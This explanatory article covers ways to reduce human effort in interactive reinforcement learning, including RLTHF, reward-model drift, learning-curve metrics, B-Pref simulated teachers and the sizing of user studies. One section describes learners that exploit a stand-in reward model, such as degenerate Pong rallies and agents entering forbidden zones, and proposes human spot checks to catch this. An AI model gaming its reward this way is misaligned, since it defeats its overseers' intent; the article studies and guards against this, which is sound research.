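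Their system stores advice as ripple-down rules, which let people without engineering skills build a set of rules step by step. When a rule gives the wrong answer, the person adds an exception to it. For the cup-sorting robot, "if the cup is red, turn left" would cover every red cup, and the teacher might later add "unless the arm is already over the left-hand bin".

A rule like this could replace dozens of separate answers, and the teacher can read it to see what the robot will do. But a carelessly written rule will cause the same mistake everywhere it applies. Rules also need conditions that the robot can check, such as a cup's colour. A teacher who likes the way a robot moves may find it much easier to compare two clips than to write down why.

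### Sending only doubtful comparisons to people

Language models can also save effort, because an existing model can often predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The planner can have the model label the easy pairs and send people only the doubtful ones.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested this on two collections of human comparisons. One contains replies from an AI assistant, and the other contains summaries of online posts. The method works as follows:

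1. A general language model, here OpenAI's GPT-4o, labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels, and the program ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
3. Where they agree strongly, the program keeps the label. Where they disagree strongly, it reverses the label without asking anyone.
4. People label some of the pairs where the reward model is weakly for or against the existing label.
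5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted several times, and on the labels that the program trusts. The program then ranks the pairs again.

Researchers from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, measured how often the reward models agreed with people on pairs kept out of training. For assistant replies, human labels on 6% of pairs raised agreement from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. For summaries, human labels on 7% of pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%.

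They then used the labels to train language models and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the trained models' answers with the starting model's.

| Source of labels | Win rate, assistant replies | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

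Random selection helps little because people spend most of their effort on pairs that GPT-4o already labeled correctly. If a quarter of its labels are wrong, checking a random 6% of pairs will correct only about 1.5% of the dataset. Even perfect selection could correct only 6%, so much of the improvement must come from the reward model applying people's corrections to similar pairs. How well it does this depends on how the labels are weighted and filtered. When Xu and colleagues counted each human label only once and stopped filtering out doubtful machine labels, accuracy for assistant replies was 75.8% after five rounds of human answers, compared with 87.7% for the full method.

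The selected labels did slightly better than an entirely human set, which the researchers attribute to removing noisy and biased labels. The win rates came from a language model's judgments, so these small differences don't show that people would prefer the resulting answers.

The 6% is also a share of labels, not of working time, and the selected pairs are the difficult ones. If each takes three times as long as an average pair, labeling them would still take 18% of the time needed to label the full dataset. Labeling only difficult pairs could also tire people sooner than labeling a normal mixture.

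### Why the answers need renewing

A reward model that stands in for the teacher can be accurate on average and still mislead the learner. Suppose it scores 999 actions out of 1,000 correctly and badly overrates the last one. A learner that acts at random would rarely choose that action, so the model would be 99.9% accurate when tested on that learner's behaviour. But a learner that maximises the predicted reward would end up choosing the overrated action nearly every time.

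Christiano and colleagues saw something similar when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early clips showed a beginner's play, so they could teach the model only part of what matters in the game. Asking for comparisons throughout training avoided the problem. The Road Runner learner's late discovery shows that a stand-in can also fail after a long period of good results.

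In *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the technical explainer site Arbital, Paul Christiano gives a general reason why such answers are expensive. People can label a set of photographs once and use it to train any number of image classifiers. But when they judge what a learner does, their answers are about that learner's own behaviour. A different learner, or the same learner after more training, will do different things and reach different situations, so the earlier answers may not apply.

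His example is a program that answers questions. Its designers could collect answers from people, reward the program for imitating them, and reuse the answers for every new version. The program would then have no reason to use plain, mechanical language that it handles well, or to admit that it doesn't know something any person would know. If people scored the program's own answers instead, it could be rewarded for both, but they would have to keep scoring as the answers changed.

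Christiano proposes three ways to reduce the cost of human feedback. A second model can learn to predict people's scores while the learner trains, people can concentrate on the most informative cases, and the learner can combine their feedback with cheaper data. He expected the first to be difficult to do well. He also thought comparisons might suit the second model better than scores, because a rating scale has to become stricter as the learner improves, while a judgement that one answer is better than another can remain valid. Ji and Chen's findings about drifting ratings are consistent with this.

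Later experiments support much of the argument but suggest that feedback is sometimes easier to reuse. Saunders and colleagues' Pong blocker, trained while a person watched one learner, also stopped every harmful action by several others, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The zone was a fixed part of the screen, so a different learner could not find a new way of being in it. In Road Runner, there were more ways to die, and feedback from early training was not enough. Feedback about simple, visible conditions is therefore likely to be safer to reuse than feedback about the quality of complex behaviour.

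In the Arbital essay, Christiano thinks that methods with more human interaction tend to be better for keeping AI systems under control, and he wants to make them affordable. But if the planner uses a stand-in to replace people in most of the training, some of that control depends on a model that the learner may exploit. It is safest to spend part of the saving on regular checks.

The planner can check whether the reward model still agrees with the teacher by showing the teacher 50 new pairs of clips from time to time, including some that compare the learner's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. At 4 seconds per pair, this takes a little over three minutes. If the reward model used to agree with the teacher on 85% of new pairs and now agrees on 65%, the drop is about three times the standard error and probably real. The planner should also look at which clips the teacher prefers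 when the two disagree. If the predicted reward has risen while the teacher prefers the older clips, the learner is probably exploiting a mistake in the reward model, and training should stop until the model has learned from new answers.

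## Testing a claim that a method saves human effort

A claim that a method saves effort involves two quantities: how well the learner performs, and how much work the teacher did to get it there. Many experiments measure only one of them properly. A researcher can test such a claim with this procedure:

1. Choose the unit of human cost and the main measure of performance before the experiment starts.
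2. Record every human cost in that unit, from the first demonstration to the last answer.
3. Test the learner at several points in training, without the teacher's help.
4. Plot its performance against human cost, and again against practice.
5. Compare the methods at equal human cost, at more than one level.
6. Include learners that ask at random and at fixed intervals, as often as the new method does.
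7. Use simulated teachers to narrow the choice of methods, then test the best ones with people.

### Costs that reports often omit

The effort of giving initial demonstrations or feedback during pretraining is easy to overlook, because the teacher has finished before the learning curve begins. In the word-copying study, participants judged an average of three actions with Active AMPS. But Kessler Faulkner and colleagues had first trained the robot for 47 actions with requests at fixed intervals, or about 16 requests. If a person had answered them, watching those 47 actions would have taken over a quarter of an hour. The comparison of the three methods is fair because they all started from the same pretraining, but the three judgements don't include all the feedback used to teach the robot.

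Tuning a method can take more human time than the teaching itself. SPARQ has three settings to choose for each kind of task, and trying every combination of three values for each would take 27 training runs. At 20 minutes of teaching per run, that is nine hours. Muraleedharan and J H offer rules of thumb that would avoid most of this work, but they tried them on only one simulated task.

Watching without answering also belongs in the total. Researchers can measure it by timing how long each person faces the learner.

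A stopping rule can also depend on human work that is left out of the reported effort. Sporring describes a medical image labelling study in which the researchers used results on their test images to decide when to stop training. Someone had to label those images, and using them this way meant the final test was no longer independent of the training.

### When one score misleads

Suppose that two methods teach a robot to sort cups, and a researcher tests the robot after every ten minutes of human time.

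| Human minutes | Success with method A | Success with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 70% | 50% |
| 20 | 75% | 65% |
| 30 | 78% | 80% |
| 40 | 80% | 90% |

B has the better final score, but A is the better choice for anyone with less than about 28 minutes to teach. Readers would miss this if a paper gave only the final scores. If it stopped at ten minutes, they would choose A even when they could teach for 40 minutes and do better with B.

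Plotting the results only against practice time could hide A's advantage. Suppose A requests feedback rarely and uses 10 minutes of human time in two hours of practice, while B uses 40. If both spread their requests evenly, B is ahead at every point on the practice plot because it has always had four times as much help. The practice plot is still useful because robot time also costs money. It also shows how performance changes after a learner stops requesting feedback, whereas a plot against human time shows any further improvement only as a vertical line.

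Researchers often reduce a whole curve to one number, such as time to threshold, which is the human time a learner needs to reach a chosen level of performance. Sporring gives an example from Crayons, a 2003 program that learned to find skin in images from people's brush strokes. Ten people used it with two learning algorithms. They reached the target accuracy in three to four minutes on average with the algorithm that took longer to update after each correction, and in more than ten minutes with the faster one. The slower algorithm generalised better from each correction, so people needed less time overall.

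Which method saves time can depend on the threshold. In the cup-sorting example, A reaches 70% first (10 minutes versus about 23), but B reaches 80% first (30 minutes versus 40). A never reaches 85%, so it has no time to compare at that threshold. Time to threshold also doesn't measure how much a learner improves after passing the threshold, and an unsteady learner may pass it once by luck.

In *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) avoided the problem of missing times in their robot-arm experiments. They found which group of learners reached a threshold first, then compared every group's best result up to that point. In the example, B reaches 80% at 30 minutes, when A is at 78%, so the two methods are only two percentage points apart, although A needs another ten minutes to reach the threshold.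 Comparing best results can overstate the performance of a learner that does well briefly and then gets worse.

The area under the learning curve uses all the tests. For each interval, the researcher averages the scores at its two ends and multiplies by its length:

area = sum of (average of the two scores × minutes between them)

Dividing the area by the total time gives the average success rate over the session, which is about 71% for A and 65% for B. A therefore has the larger area, although B produces the better robot. The area is a good summary if the robot does useful work while it learns, but a poor one if only the finished policy matters. The comparison also depends on where the plot ends. If both methods stayed at their final level, B would overtake A in total area after 63 minutes.

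The researcher also has to decide when to measure performance. In a comparison of two microscopy programs that Sporring reviews, five people worked equally fast with both, at 0.7 seconds per object. One program was more accurate on the images people were labelling (0.76 against 0.72), but the other did better on new images afterwards (0.51 against 0.42). A report on a robot should likewise give its success both during teaching and when it later acts alone.

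### Baselines that ask as often

A learner that chooses its requests carefully may do well only because it asks the right number of times. SPARQ looked efficient compared with a learner that asked at every step, but not compared with one that asked at random about as often. To match the number of requests, the researcher can run the new method first, count its requests, and allow the same number to a learner that asks at random and to one that asks at fixed intervals.

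The new method may still outperform these baselines because it requests feedback early, rather than because it chooses good states. If it makes 150 of its 200 requests in the first quarter of training, a third baseline could match that timing with 150 random requests in the first quarter and 50 random requests later. Any remaining advantage would come from the choice of states.

The same number of requests can take different amounts of human work. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* compares advice about single states with advice in the form of rules. Both learners received the same information in the same amount, which makes the comparison a fair test of how well they use it. But a person might take much longer to write a rule than to name an action, so a claim about effort would also need timings.

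### What simulated teachers can establish

A researcher can repeat an experiment hundreds of times with a simulated teacher, which starts every run in the same condition, and can change one property of the teacher at a time. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) notes that studies with people are expensive and hard to reproduce, partly because participants tire and learn as they go.

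Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, propose three phases:

1. Build a model of the teacher, with settings for human traits such as accuracy.
2. Build the learner, including how it interprets the teacher's advice and how long it remembers it.
3. Run the learner with many versions of the teacher and compare the results.

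The simulated teacher can use either a fixed set of rules or probabilities taken from real people's behaviour. Bignold and colleagues also give three principles for judging it: it should do nothing that the intended users would not do, it should be able to do everything they might do, and it should sometimes behave unusually instead of always acting like the average person.

The researchers demonstrated the method on Mountain Car with a simulated teacher. The teacher approved an action if it accelerated the car in the direction the car was already moving, and the learner added 1 to its reward for approval or subtracted 1 for disapproval. The researchers varied the teacher's accuracy and availability, each from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, which made 36 teachers. Each teacher taught 100 learners. The same experiment with people would take 600 hours if each run took ten minutes.

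When the teacher was always right, a small amount of feedback greatly improved learning, and further feedback brought diminishing gains. When the teacher was always available, performance worsened quickly as accuracy fell. The largest drop came at 40% accuracy, where most judgements were wrong. Bignold and colleagues conclude that a small amount of mostly accurate advice is enough to greatly speed up learning. They attribute part of the damage from wrong advice to their learner, which could not distinguish the teacher's reward from the environment's. A different algorithm might therefore be less affected.

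They call results from a simulated teacher indicative, because such a teacher does not replace a person. It also needs at least a partial solution to the task before it can teach. They add that building a realistic simulated teacher takes time, and that the method may not be worthwhile if it takes too long.

Experiments with simulated teachers can show how a learner responds to a certain number of answers with certain faults, but not whether people have those faults. Simulated teachers also don't always set an upper limit on performance, since uninstructed people taught better than the simulated teacher in the Pac-Man study of silence.

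### Making simulated teachers less ideal

A short pilot with a few people can supply realistic settings for the main faults.

| Fault | How to simulate it | What to measure in a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Reverse some answers at random | Accuracy on questions with known answers |
| Delay | Apply the answer to a later state | Seconds between an action and the response |
| Skipped answers | Give no answer to some questions | Which questions people skip |
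| Short memory | Give more weight to the end of a clip | Whether reordering a clip changes the answer |
| Limited availability | Remove the teacher for whole periods | How long people stay away |
| Narrow knowledge | Answer only in some parts of the task | Where people say they don't know |
| Changing standards | Alter the goal or rating scale during training | Ratings of the same clip early and late |

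The pattern of a teacher's absences matters as well as the total. Harnack and colleagues suggest that a teacher who answers at random with a fixed probability resembles one who takes breaks. But if that probability is 50%, each absence lasts only two steps on average. A person who goes to lunch misses thousands of steps in a row, perhaps including the first time the robot tries something dangerous.

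The best-known set of imperfect simulated teachers comes from Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learners that ask people to compare two clips. It has two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. The program knows the true reward of every step, so it can work out which clip is really better, and then answers as one of six teachers:

- The ideal teacher always picks the clip with the higher total reward.
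- The noisy teacher usually picks the better clip, but is less reliable when the totals are close.
- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- The skipping teacher doesn't answer if both clips are poor.
- The equal teacher calls the clips equal if their totals are close.
- The short-memory teacher multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip.

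For the short-memory teacher, a step ten before the last counts 35% as much as the last one. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) explains that the noisy teacher errs mainly on close comparisons, whereas the mistaken teacher errs equally often on easy and hard ones, and no reward function can account for its answers. The noisy teacher's accuracy also depends on the scale of the reward. With B-Pref's settings, it picks the better clip 73% of the time if the totals differ by 1 and almost always if they differ by 10, so researchers who use it should report how often it was right.

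B-Pref compares learners after the same maximum number of questions. For the walking tasks, it divides each learner's score by that of a learner with access to the true reward:

normalised return = return when learning from comparisons ÷ return when learning from the true reward

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, with ten runs of each. PEBBLE did better in most tasks. Both learned fairly efficiently from teachers who never gave a wrong answer, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. In four-legged walking, the learners did better when the teacher could skip a question or call the clips equal than with an ideal teacher that had to choose a winner every time.

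The researchers also tested ways of choosing questions for PEBBLE in four-legged walking. Choosing the pairs the reward model was least sure about worked better than choosing pairs at random, but choosing pairs to cover as many different situations as possible did not. The uncertain pairs were more often nearly equal. A program can judge such pairs instantly, but a person may find them slow and tiring to judge, so the advantage per question could shrink or disappear when measured per minute of the person's time. Asking more of the questions early or late in training, with the same total, made little difference in most tasks.

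Lee and colleagues summarised the ten runs with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. This prevents one lucky run from determining the result of the comparison. It can also hide a complete failure in one run out of ten, which matters to someone who will train a single robot, so researchers should also report how many runs failed.

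B-Pref gives each teacher only one fault, and acknowledges that this may not match how people behave. Real teachers have several faults at once. For example, if a teacher answers 60 of 100 requests and gets 80% of those right, the learner receives 48 correct answers, 12 wrong ones and no answer to the other 40 requests. Later researchers have reused B-Pref's faults, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to judgements of single clips.

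Errors can also depend on what the clips show. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated teachers who made more mistakes when, for example, the two clips looked alike. They tested RIME, a method that tries to detect and discard mistakes, with 10% to 40% of answers wrong. Methods without such a filter did better in most settings. RIME's designers built it for mistakes spread evenly over all questions, so a test with only that kind of mistake would have made it look more reliable than it is. In two-legged walking, however, RIME performed better with mistakes linked to large differences in joint forces than with evenly spread ones.

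A fixed error rate also can't reproduce drifting standards like those that Ji and Chen found in people's ratings.

Direct comparisons of simulated and human teachers give mixed results. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the same method with answers from each kind of teacher on seven robot datasets. The average score was 78.6 with simulated answers and 75.5 with human answers. Most scores were nearly the same with either teacher, but one for two-legged walking was 108.1 with simulated answers and 90.8 with human answers. Two of the scores for simulated answers are identical, as are their margins of error, which suggests a copying mistake in the table.

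Simulations can also underestimate the work. Sporring reports that image programs needed about 5% to 29% more clicks to reach the same accuracy when researchers placed simulated clicks where real people tend to click than when they used conventional simulated clicks. When a language model plays the person, the result also depends on which model the researchers choose. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), a test of assistants that help a simulated person cook, the same assistant succeeded in time in 28.9% of episodes with one model as the user and 2.2% with another. Researchers who use such a simulation should check whether their ranking of methods holds with several models.

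### Designing a study with people

In a sound study, each person tries every method. People differ widely in how fast they work and how well they teach, and comparing each person with themselves removes much of that variation. But practice can favour later methods and tiredness earlier ones, so the researcher has to balance the order of methods across participants.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues had 12 participants try three methods, and used each of the six possible orders twice. In any given round, everyone copied the same list of words whichever method they were using, so an easy list couldn't favour one method. The robot also sorted different colours in each round to make it clear that it was starting again.

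If people always use two methods in the same order, the order could affect the comparison. Sporring describes a study in which two people spent equal time labelling images by correcting a program's mistakes and by labelling everything themselves. The program's later measurements matched the reference slightly better after corrections (0.80) than after full labelling (0.75), but the difference was not significant. The corrections also always came first, so the people may have been more tired or more practised when they labelled everything themselves.

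Balancing the order in which people try the methods doesn't remove every effect of order. A method may seem pleasant only because it follows a frustrating one. As a check, the researcher can compare only each person's first session, although this leaves less data for each method.

If the claim is about teachers who have other work, participants also need a second task, such as copying words. The researcher should tell participants how to divide their effort between that task and the teaching, and should score both.

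Sessions also have to be long enough for people to tire. The rounds in the word-copying study suited a first test of interruptions but were too short to test fatigue. If people will teach for an hour at a time, the study's sessions should last an hour, with one method per day so that tiredness from one doesn't carry over to the next. Recording accuracy and output in each ten-minute block would show when each method starts to tire people.

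### How many people to recruit

To plan the number of participants, the researcher needs to know how much the difference between two methods varies from person to person. The size of an effect is:

effect size = average difference ÷ standard deviation of people's differences

With 12 people, a paired test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting smaller effects requires many more people.

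| Effect size | People needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 0.3 | 90 |

In the word-copying study, participants copied 16 more words on average with Active AMPS than with requests at fixed intervals. The published test result implies that this difference had a standard deviation of about 21 words across participants, so a study of 12 people had at least an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 19 words or more. If the true difference was 16 words, the chance was about two in three. Detecting a difference of 19 words would have taken more than 90 people if each participant had used only one method.

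A claim that a method saves effort usually includes the claim that the learner performs just as well. Finding no significant difference in performance is not enough to support this second claim, because a small study can easily miss a real loss. Suppose that 12 people each teach a robot with both methods, and that the difference in success rate between the methods averages zero across people, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference then runs from 6.4 points worse to 6.4 points better.

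The researcher should decide before the study how large a loss would be acceptable. These results support the claim if the limit is 10 points, but not if it is 3. The study would need about 45 people to narrow the interval enough for a 3-point limit.
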